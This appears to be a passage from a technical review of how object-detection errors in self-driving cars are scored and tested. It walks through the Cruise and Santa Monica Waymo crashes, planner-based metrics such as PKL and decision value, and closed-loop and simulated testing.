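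A requirement on the planner would be simpler, because the car had already stopped and only had to stay where it was. After any contact that might involve a person, or when a pedestrian tracked close to the car disappears from the object list, the car should remain stationary until a sensor or a remote human has confirmed that nobody is underneath. In these cases, the absence of a detection would no longer be enough for the car to move, as it usually is. This requirement would also have covered the error in the car's own position, which a requirement on the detector alone would have missed.

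The drawback is that cars would sometimes block traffic after trivial bumps. That matters to an operator whose cars already have a reputation for obstruction. Smart Cities Dive describes complaints about stranded Cruise vehicles and interference with emergency vehicles from the start of the service in 2022. It is unclear whether those complaints influenced the design, but they create pressure to choose the less cautious response, as false alarms did at Uber.

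The crash also shows how a company's reporting can break the operational loop. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Anyone who heard only about the first impact would have blamed the other driver and learned nothing about the pullover. Cruise later said it had updated the software to correct the underlying faults.

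### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. Waymo claimed that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. The company said in a press statement, reproduced in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

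According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draw on video from the school and the car, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car, and ran across the road between that vehicle and a large SUV stopped in front of it. Early accounts had instead described her running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The Waymo car hit her near its front right headlight, so she had almost cleared it. The NTSB confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but gives no speed at impact.

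If Waymo's figures are right, the margin was very small. With the 0.3 s delay and 6 m/s² braking of the earlier 40 m example, a car needs about 6.5 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, so the girl would have been about that far away when she came into view.

| Speed when the child appears 6.5 m ahead | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at about 21 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits her at about 13 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at about 6 mph |
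| 15 mph | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 10 mph | Stops 3.5 m short |

On these assumptions, either driving 2 mph slower or braking a tenth of a second earlier would have prevented the collision. A detector running at ten frames a second could have gained that tenth of a second by reporting the girl one frame sooner, but average precision doesn't measure how quickly a detector reports a new object. A faster detector still couldn't have detected her behind the SUV. If she had come into view 2 m closer to the car, braking one frame earlier would not have prevented the collision, but a car travelling at 10 mph would still have stopped in time.

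In its statement to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo also cited its own peer-reviewed model to estimate that the impact would have been at about 14 mph with an attentive human driving. This is evidence that the car reacted quickly, but the comparison seems to give the human driver the same starting speed and position. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

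The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time and place, and it notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The investigation also covers speed limits in school zones and the car's behaviour after the impact.

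The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but gentle acceleration from 15 mph at the boundary would also have brought it to 17 mph before it braked. The car's speed record would show whether it had been speeding, but the NTSB's preliminary findings do not include it. Even if the car obeyed both limits, that would not settle whether its speed was safe, because a child is as likely to run out just past the school zone as just inside it.

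Neither agency had published a conclusion when it last reported on the crash. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause in March 2026. A later Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's investigation but no outcome. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and chooses speeds in them, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

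This crash calls for a requirement on speed where the view is blocked. The planner needs to know which areas the sensors cannot see, as well as which objects they have detected, and to choose a speed that allows for someone coming out of a hidden area. If a child runs out at 3 m/s from a gap 1 m to the side of the car's path, she enters the path a third of a second later. At 17 mph, the car will stop in time if it is more than 7.1 m from the line she is running along when she appears. If it is less than 2.5 m away, its front will already have passed when she enters the path, though she may run into its side. Anywhere in the 4.6 m between, the front of the car hits her. At 10 mph this stretch shrinks to 1.5 m. It disappears only when the car is barely moving, so a strict rule that the car must always be able to stop would be unworkable.

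A workable requirement would therefore limit the chance and speed of an impact. Slowing down adds little delay in a case like this one, since passing a 30 m queue at 10 mph instead of 17 mph takes less than 3 s longer. Along a kilometre of parked cars, the same caution would add more than a minute and a half and hold up everyone behind. The planner needs a way to distinguish the two streets, and the posted limit changed 12 m too early to help. The school drop-off itself was better evidence, with children on the pavement, a crossing guard and cars stopping to let passengers out. A detector can box all of these correctly without reporting that a drop-off is under way.

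## Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

The faults behind these three crashes would barely have changed average precision. A more direct way to score an error is to run the planner once on the true list of objects and once on the detector's list, then compare the two plans.

Let s be the list of objects that are really there, ŝ the detector's list, and π the planner, which turns a list into an action. The errors in ŝ are decision-relevant if

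π(ŝ) ≠ π(s)

This definition is easy to check by hand when the planner is simple. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Ho, 2026) and *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) use the same controller, which can only brake. Both papers are preprints and they share two authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

The controller ignores everything outside a corridor 2.4 m wide in front of the car. For each object in the corridor, it works out how hard the car must brake to stop 2 m short. If the largest of these values is below 1 m/s², the car keeps its speed. From 1 m/s² it decelerates, and from 3.5 m/s² it brakes hard. For a stationary object at distance d, ignoring any delay,

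deceleration needed = v² ÷ (2 × (d − 2))

At 50 km/h, a pedestrian 40 m ahead requires 2.5 m/s², so the car decelerates.

### Three errors to test the definition

Suppose the detector misses a car parked behind a garden wall, 5 m to the side. The car is outside the corridor, so the controller does the same thing whether or not the detector reports it. The miss may lower recall, but it is not decision-relevant.

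The answer is less clear for hidden objects that do matter. A cautious planner that knew about the girl behind the SUV in Santa Monica would have slowed down earlier. By the definition, leaving her off the list was a decision-relevant error, although no detector could have avoided it. An evaluator should leave such objects out of s to score the detector and keep them in to score the whole car.

Now suppose the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, 1 m wide and centred 2 m to the side of the car's centre line. The braking controller ignores this phantom because its corridor extends only 1.2 m to each side. A planner that slows down near people at the kerb would react to it, so whether the false detection matters depends on the car's planner. It also depends on the phantom's position. If the phantom were half a metre closer, at 1.5 m, it would overlap the corridor and the braking controller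 would react to it as if it were in the middle of the road.

The hardest case is two obstacles that each justify hard braking. At 50 km/h, a stopped van 25 m ahead requires braking at 4.2 m/s², and a pedestrian 28 m ahead requires 3.7 m/s². If the detector misses either one, the car still brakes hard for the other. If it misses both, the car keeps its speed. Deleting one object at a time from the true list would therefore suggest that neither miss matters, while restoring one object at a time to the detector's list would suggest that both do. Relevance depends on the whole set of errors, so adding up scores for single errors can give the wrong total.

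The definition also needs a tolerance for planners with finer control, because a planner that can choose any deceleration will react slightly to almost every error near its path. In one test with a planner that outputs trajectories, Pham Cong and colleagues counted two plans as the same if they were within 0.5 m of each other. Even with a tolerance, the definition only covers whether the plan changed, not how much it changed or whether the change made the driving worse.

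### Measuring how far the plan moves

The best-known measure of how much an error changes the plan is planning KL divergence (PKL), which Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. As a stand-in for the planner, it uses a neural network trained on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. The network takes a map and the boxes from the past two seconds, and outputs the probability that the car will be in each 0.3 m square around it at each quarter-second over about the next four seconds.

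To score a detector, the evaluator runs the network once with the true boxes, which gives the probabilities P, and once with the detector's boxes, which gives Q. The difference between them at each future moment is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all squares, of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

PKL is the sum of these differences over the future moments, and it is zero if the detector is perfect. Suppose there are only two squares, "drive on" and "stop". With the true boxes, the network gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A phantom in the car's path changes these to 20% and 80%, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.15. A phantom in a row of parked cars might change them only to 88% and 12%, and the divergence would then be about 0.002.

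PKL gave sensible results in several tests. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, the nuScenes Detection Score stayed about the same whichever five they chose, while PKL was higher when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster. They also placed false detections at every point of a grid around the car, and the ones with the highest PKL were mostly along its likely path. For MEGVII, then a leading lidar detector, PKL was highest when it falsely detected an object directly in front of the car.

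They also showed people pairs of error sets that PKL and the nuScenes score ranked differently, and asked which set was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL ranked as worse. This is modest support, because the respondents were online workers without technical training, and some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

PKL measures the size of a change in the plan but not its direction, which is a weakness for safety. If the true boxes give "stop" a 90% probability and a missed object lowers that to 20%, the divergence is 1.15, the same as for the phantom that caused a needless stop.

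PKL also depends on how well its planning network imitates a driver. The network's most likely position was 1.27 m from the car's real one on average, and it had no information about the route. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that such a planner may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection. It also found that PKL and mAP generally ranked detectors similarly, but differed with speed, traffic density, rain and darkness. For the MEGVII detector, PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving very slowly, although mAP was almost the same (0.49 and 0.51). This makes sense because there is often no driving decision to make when the car is stationary.

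Many planners output a single plan instead of a set of probabilities. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL divergence, which requires randomness in the controller or the data. Without randomness, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the two plans differ. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows that after adding a little randomness to the single plan, the squared distance between the two plans sets an upper limit on the divergence, so an evaluator can measure that distance instead.

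Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, raise a more basic objection. If PKL gets worse, the evaluator can't tell whether the detector or that particular neural planner is to blame. They propose using a cost function instead, meaning a formula for what any planner should try to minimise, such as distance from the goal, sharp control inputs and closeness to other vehicles. They learn the weight of each term from recorded driving. The gradient of the cost with respect to another vehicle's position then measures how much the plan depends on that vehicle, and an evaluator can use it to weight ordinary errors:

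weighted error = the average, over all objects, of (weight × ordinary error)

In their illustration, another vehicle approaches head-on and two predictions of its path are equally inaccurate. The gradient is 0.90 for the prediction that veers into the car's path, 0.21 for the one that steers away, and 0.57 for the true path. They set the weight to 1 plus any excess over the true path's gradient, which gives 1.33 and 1.00. The error that veers into the path therefore counts a third more. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is right only as a share of the larger score.)

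This weighting gives no extra weight to the more dangerous error, the prediction that steers away, which makes the road look safer than it is. A different weighting rule could fix that. A harder problem is that a gradient describes the effect of a small shift in an object's position, whereas a miss removes the object altogether.

### How hard the car would have to brake

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* estimates how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of an error, without using a planner. It uses only speeds and distances, and it treats misses and false detections separately.

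For a stationary object at distance R, with a reaction time of 0.3 s, the braking needed is

deceleration = v² ÷ (2 × (R − 0.3 × v))

If the object is moving, the closing speed replaces v, and a fuller version for missed objects also includes the object's acceleration. The score for a miss, the Maximum Deceleration Rate, is the highest value reached while the detector is missing the object. For the pedestrian 40 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the value is 2.7 m/s² in the first frame. It reaches 5.9 m/s² after 14 missed frames, just within the 6 m/s² available to the car in the earlier example, and 6.4 m/s² after 15. The score therefore rises as the margin disappears, a change that recall and a yes-or-no test of relevance would not show.

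The score for a false detection is the speed the car would lose by braking for it, calculated as the average braking required multiplied by how long the detection lasts. In one nuScenes recording, a tracker reported a phantom object ahead of the car for 19 s. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but over that time the car would have lost 7.2 m/s of its roughly 8 m/s speed. A score based on the worst single frame would have made this error look minor.

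The steering score estimates the sideways acceleration needed to get clear, which is twice the sideways distance divided by the square of the time available. It can overstate the danger. In a recording where a detector missed a vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 s, the braking score fell to zero as both vehicles stopped, but the steering score remained high.

A filter first removes errors that could not lead to a collision within five seconds, given assumed limits on acceleration. It ignores lanes and road boundaries, so the car behind the garden wall could pass the filter and receive a braking score as if it were in the road. Even so, 65% to 93% of the errors on two public datasets fell below the chosen thresholds for criticality. The share depends on those thresholds, but it supports the claim that most detection errors have little effect on driving. According to the paper, the metrics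 are meant for screening errors and do not replace closed-loop tests.

### When better detection makes the decision worse

All of these measures compare a detector with perfect perception. An engineer more often has to choose between two imperfect detectors, and will usually expect the one that finds more objects to produce better driving. Pham Cong and Ho tested that expectation by running the same camera detector on images reduced to 320 pixels and again on images of 640 pixels. They define the decision value of the sharper image as

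V = L(action chosen at 320 pixels) − L(action chosen at 640 pixels)

where L is a loss, a penalty calculated against the true scene. For the braking controller, the loss increases if the car brakes too little, brakes needlessly or changes its command. V is positive if the sharper image led to a better action and negative if it led to a worse one.

On 85 nuScenes scenes, the sharper images changed the braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8%. The decision got worse in about 40% of those 273 frames. Across all the datasets, detectors and planners tested with positions estimated from camera images, that share ranged from 34% to 62%.

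One of their examples shows how this can happen. At 320 pixels, the detector missed a bus standing outside the car's corridor, and the car correctly kept its speed. At 640 pixels, it detected the bus, but the software had to estimate the bus's position from a single camera image. It placed the bus inside the corridor, so the car braked hard unnecessarily. The original miss was harmless, like missing the car behind the wall. Detecting the bus improved recall but introduced a position error that affected the plan.

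False detections are another cause. When the researchers gave correctly matched objects their true positions, many decisions still got worse. In 76% of those frames, the controller reacted to a false detection produced by the sharper image. Needless braking accounted for most of the harm in the smaller experiments, but too little braking accounted for 60% of it on all 850 nuScenes scenes, so the harm went beyond comfort.

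The 34–62% range should be compared with about 50%, the share of affected decisions that would get worse if one detector replaced another that was equally good but made different errors. Pham Cong and Ho found 45.5% and 52.4% for two such pairs, and 40.7% to 44.2% for three clear upgrades. By this count, a clear upgrade was only a little better than a swap between equally good detectors. But the count does not measure how large each change was. On the 85 scenes, the improvements outweighed the harm, reducing total braking loss by 16%. On all 850 scenes, the estimated fall was 1%, with an uncertainty range from an 18% increase to a 17% fall.

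These results come from a weak perception system with one camera, no lidar, and a detector trained on everyday photographs instead of driving data. Lidar would probably have placed the bus correctly. The controller also reacted to single frames, without a tracker to remove brief false detections. However, requiring an object to persist for three frames changed the harmed share by at most 6.8 percentage points on KITTI. The experiment shows that a better detection score does not guarantee better decisions, but its percentages should not be applied to a commercial self-driving car.

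The experiment also tested PKL as a predictor by using it to choose which fifth of the frames would get sharper images. For the braking controller, choosing by PKL achieved 24% of the best possible improvement, compared with 12% for choosing at random and 58% for choosing by a risk-weighted count of errors. PKL achieved 87% when the aim was to match what its own neural planner would do with perfect detections, but only 36% with the same planner when the aim was to match what the human driver did. So PKL mostly measures the effect on its own planner, much as Ivanovic and Pavone feared.

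### Finding where a miss would matter

Comparing plans after the fact requires the true scene, which a car on the road does not have. Pham Cong and colleagues work in the other direction. They add an imaginary object to the detected scene, check whether the planner's action changes, and repeat this across a grid of positions. The positions where it changes make up the decision-sensitivity field:

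Z(S) = all object states x for which π(S plus an object at x) ≠ π(S)

S is the planner's current list, and a state includes position and motion. Philion and colleagues similarly used phantoms to map their planner offline, but here the car uses the map to decide where to look more carefully.

For the braking controller, the field is a strip of road in front of the car. Its length depends on the car's speed and what the car is already doing. The controller's range is limited to 80 m. The distances below are for a stationary object.

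| Speed | Field if the car is keeping its speed | Field if it is already decelerating | Field if it is already braking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Up to 37 m | Up to 12 m | None |
| 50 km/h | Up to 80 m | Up to 30 m | None |
| 70 km/h | Up to 80 m | Up to 56 m | None |

The field is empty during hard braking because no stronger action is available. The detections may still be wrong, since the car could be braking for a phantom. The method therefore also checks the "support", a set of detections sufficient to justify the current action. For this controller, the support includes every object that would justify the action on its own. The van and the pedestrian in the example both belong to it, so the method avoids the mistake of testing one deletion at a time.

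The car first runs the detector on a low-resolution image and calculates a provisional action. It then examines that action's field and support at high resolution, updates the list, and recalculates the action. If the new action has a different field or support, the car examines those regions too, and repeats the process until there are no new regions to examine.

A theorem states when this gives exactly the same action as examining the whole image at high resolution. It has four conditions:

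- Objects that would not change the action one at a time must not change it together.
- Removing detections outside the support must not change the action, even if one unseen object outside the field is added.
- The detector must report the same objects, in the same positions, in a cropped region as in the whole image.
- The examined regions must contain every object in the field that high-resolution detection of the whole image would find.

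The proof starts from the final list, which matches the high-resolution result in the examined regions by the third condition. Any remaining low-resolution detections are outside the support, so removing them does not change the plan. Any high-resolution objects still missing are outside the field, so adding them to complete the high-resolution list does not change the plan either.

The braking controller meets the first two conditions because it responds only to the object that requires the hardest braking. A planner that added up the braking required for several objects would not meet them. Two objects that each required 0.6 m/s² would have no effect separately, but together they would exceed the threshold of 1 m/s². The conditions on the detector hold only approximately, because cropping an image can change the detector's output.

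In tests on three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as whole-image detection in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while processing about a quarter as many pixels. These figures are less impressive given that the low-resolution detector alone matched in 79% to 93% of frames, because most frames need no braking. In frames that did require braking, the method matched in 95% to 96%, compared with 88% to 91% for whole-image detection at a resolution of 512 pixels. The method had little room to improve, since shifting the image by one pixel changed the high-resolution detector's own action in about 1% of frames.

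A method can also match the high-resolution detector and still be wrong. On nuScenes, the high-resolution detector led the car to brake in only 69% of the episodes that required it, and the new method did so in 67%. A detector may fail to recognise an object even when it is applied to the right place. The method found only 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists who mattered to the decision and whom the low-resolution detector had missed.

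Pham Cong and colleagues then let the controller brake in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran each of 155 routes three times, while a separate program steered.

| Image given to the detector | Required braking episodes missed, per run | Needless hard braking, per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 320 pixels | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| Whole image, 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
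| Whole image, 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| 320 pixels, with field and support checked at high resolution | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

The reduction in needless hard braking is the clearest result. The collision figures amount to about two runs out of 465 for the new method and five for the whole image at 960 pixels, too few to show a difference. Even with the new method, the car braked hard needlessly about three times per run, so the test used a crude driver.

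The field is probably more useful for a detector requirement than the reduction in pixels. It defines, in metres of road, where a missed detection would change the car's action, so an evaluator could measure recall there instead of over the whole scene.

### High scores and broken rules

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a detector with a high enough standard score will be safe whatever the planner does. The method searches for sets of detection errors that score as highly as possible and still make the planner break a driving rule, such as the rule against colliding with another vehicle.

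The search starts by hiding one vehicle from the planner for a whole simulated drive. If this causes a collision, the program looks for the shortest gap in detection that still causes one. It then makes small random changes, such as restoring some missing detections with slight position errors, and keeps a change if the score rises and the car still breaks the rule.

The search found such errors for two different planners, in overtaking, turning and car-following scenarios in CARLA. The score can stay high because an error may affect only a few of the marked boxes. Suppose a 20-second recording contains 20 cars, each marked twice a second, for 800 marked boxes. If the detector misses only the car ahead, and only for 1.5 s, it misses three boxes and its recall is 99.6%. Sadeghi and colleagues also used a version of the nuScenes score with a penalty for the longest continuous gap in a track.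 This version better reflects how trackers fail, but it still gives no extra weight to the car ahead.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe these errors as isolated, which suggests that slightly different errors would often have been harmless. They chose the errors deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often a real detector would produce them. It does show that a high score alone does not prove a detector is safe.

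### One planner and one moment

Every measure in this section depends on the planner or on assumptions that stand in for one. Pham Cong and Ho found 79 nuScenes frames in which the sharper image changed the loss for both the braking controller and a learned planner. In 40 of them, it helped one and harmed the other. On nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners, the sharper image changed one published planner's safety loss in 45 of 1,440 situations and another's in five. A company that updates its planner therefore has to score its detector again, even if the detector has not changed.

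Most of the measures also evaluate only a single decision. PKL assumes that other road users do not react over the next few seconds, and decision value keeps the scene and the car's previous actions fixed. A car that has braked too little can brake harder in the next frame, so an error that changes the action may have no lasting effect. Errors can also add up. In the 40 m example at 50 km/h, the fifteenth missed frame makes a collision unavoidable, but a frame-by-frame count of relevant errors counts it the same as the first.

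Pham Cong and Ho checked whether the value of a single decision predicts what happens afterwards. They let one of the nuPlan planners continue driving in simulation for eight seconds from each of a set of starting points, and 70 of these drives ended with a different safety loss. The single-decision value predicted the direction of the difference in 57% of those 70 drives (uncertainty range 41% to 73%), so it may have been no better than chance.

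## Testing a detector in closed loop

To find out what a detection error leads to after the first decision, engineers need a closed-loop test, in which the car keeps driving.

The planner can sometimes recover from missed detections. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian 40 m ahead for five frames. At 50 km/h the car then has 33 m left and has to brake at 3.3 m/s² instead of 2.7 m/s². A frame-by-frame comparison counts five wrong decisions, but in the closed-loop test the car still stops in time.

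Errors can also compound. If the detector slightly overestimates the distance to a lorry ahead, the car follows it too closely. The lorry then hides more of the road, so the detector reports a stopped vehicle beyond it later, and the car has less room to brake.

How the car drives also determines which scenes the detector has to process. A car that brakes for false detections may stop halfway across a junction, with traffic passing close by on both sides. A recording of a human driving straight across contains few such views, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how the detector will perform when the car is stopped in the junction.

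### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Closed-loop tests are slow, so engineers would like ordinary detection scores to predict their results. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) found that these scores predict them fairly well. The researchers trained eight designs of lidar detector and kept two versions of each, one after 36 hours of training and one after 72. They tested each of the 16 detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes in CARLA, each about 1.5 km long, in heavy traffic. The tracker and the planner, a neural network called PlanT, stayed the same. The simulator supplied the lanes and traffic lights, so the detector only had to find other road users.

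CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. The table shows how strongly each offline score correlated with the closed-loop results, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Schreier and colleagues omit the minus signs from negative correlations.

| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
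|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | Below 0.805 | 0.955 |
| Average error in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision, weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Error at the end of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

These high correlations count against the claim that ordinary scores are poor predictors of driving performance. Using offline scores would also save time, since they took about four minutes to compute, while the drives took three days per detector on one graphics card.

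The two path errors are planner-based scores that measure how far the detector's errors move PlanT's plan. They predicted collisions less well than plain average precision did, even though PlanT was also driving the car. One likely reason is that path error, like PKL, ignores the direction of a change in the plan. But Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or the scores based on braking effort, and their best predictor of collisions, average precision weighted towards near objects, also counts errors by their consequences, though crudely. This weighted score tracked the driving score less well because it favours cautious cars that complete less of their routes.

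The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the nuScenes score could easily lead average precision by luck. Including half-trained versions also widens the spread in quality, which tends to raise every correlation. The offline scores come from logs of the same drives that produced the collisions, and scores from a fixed recording of someone else's driving would probably predict collisions less well.

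Even a perfect correlation would not show that any of the 16 detectors is safe enough, because the correlation would be the same if every detector caused a hundredth as many collisions. The 36 routes also total only about 54 km. If a car finished them all without a collision, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that it collides less than about once every 18 km on such routes. The test might also miss a fault that appears only when someone pushes a bicycle across a road away from a crosswalk.

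### Evidence from whole driving systems

Four later studies are relevant to the same question, but they compare planners or complete driving systems, not detectors, so none replicates the experiment.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems that other researchers had tested in both open and closed loop. For seven of them, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had no clear relation to closed-loop performance (the rank correlation was −0.36, which could easily be due to chance). For eight, the open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. In NAVSIM, the system plans four seconds of driving from recorded sensor data, and the evaluator checks the plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress.

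The progress part of that score was the best single predictor, at 0.83, while the collision part reached only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding collisions, a range too narrow to distinguish them well. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is hard to reconcile with their description of the closed-loop protocol, which reports slow driving separately.

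*iPad* (2025), a paper on an end-to-end driving system, evaluated 20 checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests that the cause may be replayed traffic, which does not react to the car. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that, because making the traffic react in its closed-loop simulations had little effect on the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores.

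*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested driving policies in more simulated towns than earlier work and found even weaker correlations between offline metrics and closed-loop performance. It attributes this to policies failing at rare and difficult moments, which an average over all frames hides. Weighting errors more heavily when uncertainty was high improved the correlation by 13% in CARLA, and tests on a small-scale physical platform supported the result.

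Offline scores probably work best for ranking systems that differ widely, such as a half-trained detector and a good one. The 20 *iPad* checkpoints differed much less because they all came from a stage when training had stabilised. A company deciding whether a software update made its detector slightly better or worse is closer to the *iPad* case, so it needs closed-loop tests more.

### Simulating the sensors

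Road tests exercise the whole closed loop, but they are slow and dangerous. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) cites an estimate that it would take at least 6.62 billion km of driving to show that a highly automated car is safe. Most closed-loop testing therefore takes place in simulation, and the main choice is how much of the sensing to simulate.

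The most complete method is to simulate the sensor data. At every step, the simulator produces camera images and lidar points for the car's current position, and the real detector processes them. Misses, false detections and flicker then occur without having to be modeled. This method takes a lot of computing time because a simulated camera has to produce images at the resolution and rate of the real one. Testing the 16 detectors in CARLA took three days each, or 48 days on a single graphics card.

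The detector may not make the same mistakes on generated images as on real ones. A rendered wet road may lack the reflection that would make the detector report a car that isn't there, or it may contain a rendering fault that causes a false detection no real street would cause. Using the CARLA simulator, Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and a low sun weakened camera detectors most. They checked their findings against recordings from a real test vehicle, but only qualitatively, so they did not measure the gap between simulation and road.

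Another method starts from a real drive. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the street from the recorded images and lidar points, then renders what the sensors would have recorded if the car had braked or steered differently. The result looks more like the real street than a scene built by an artist. But the method only works for streets where someone has already recorded a drive, and the software has to invent any surface the sensors did not record, such as whatever was hidden behind a van. The simulation also needs a model of how other road users would have reacted, since the recording shows only what they did.

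The NAVSIM benchmark avoids rendering by having the system make one plan from real images and then following that plan to the end. This takes little compute, but the detector receives no new images as the plan is carried out, so the test cannot show whether the car would have recovered from an error.

### Simulating only the errors

A much cheaper method leaves out the sensors and the detector. The simulator already has a true list of objects, and a statistical model adds errors to it before it reaches the planner. This is a perception-error model. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it as

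model(W) = W + E ≈ what the real sensors and detector would report

where W is the true list and E the error. Their earlier paper, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used models they had built by hand. In the later one they fitted the models to data, by running the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on the nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the marked objects.

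For each object, the model determines whether the detector reports it, then the error in the reported distance and direction. The chance of detection depends on whether the detector reported the object in the previous step, how much of the object is visible, and where it is, with the area around the car divided into 30° sectors and 10 m rings.

The dependence on the previous step greatly affects the chance of a long run of misses. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80%, and a car at 50 km/h can safely miss a pedestrian for at most ten frames. If every miss is independent, the chance of missing her in all of the first eleven frames is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million. Suppose instead that the chance of a miss is 90% after a miss and 2.5% after a detection. Recall is still 80%, but the chance of eleven misses is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7%.

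Piazzoni and colleagues fed their models to Apollo's planner in a simulator and ran each combination of sensors and scenario 500 times. They counted the runs in which the car came within 1 m of a pedestrian or vehicle.

| Sensors | Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | Slower vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

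In the pedestrian scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did, but it put her in the wrong place, and the planner did not identify her as in danger. The detection rate alone would not have shown this difference. The combined scenario was safer for the camera car than the pedestrian scenario, because the vehicle ahead had already slowed it down. A test on recorded frames would have missed this effect too, because it fixes the car's speed in advance.

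The model contains only the kinds of error that its designers put in. It produces no false detections, so testers cannot use it to check for needless braking. People marked the objects in its nuScenes data only twice a second, so it probably also leaves out detection gaps of two or three tenths of a second, which can be enough to end a track.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first problem with a neural network trained to imitate three camera detectors. The network learns errors for the whole scene at once, including false detections and duplicates. Simpler models that treat each object separately sometimes gave oncoming cars implausible speeds. The network matched the detectors' precision 15% to 32% more closely than the best simpler model did.

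They also measured how much the imitation changed driving decisions, which is one part of the gap between simulation and reality. A learned planner produced paths that hit something in 3.2% to 3.4% of scenes when given the real detectors' output, and in 3.4% to 3.6% when the model's most likely errors replaced the real ones, a relative increase of about 5%. The rates may be close partly because of averaging, since the two sets of errors need not cause collisions in the same scenes.

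Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for errors that would cause collisions, limiting the search to errors that were plausible under the model. This constraint was stricter than that of Sadeghi and colleagues, who only required a high detection score. The collision rate rose by up to 85%, to 6.2%, even though the harmful errors were no larger than those the real detector made on the same recordings. However, the planner made only one three-second plan for each scene, and the traffic did not react. The experiment therefore shows that plausible errors can produce a dangerous plan, but measuring how often the car recovers from it would require a closed-loop test.

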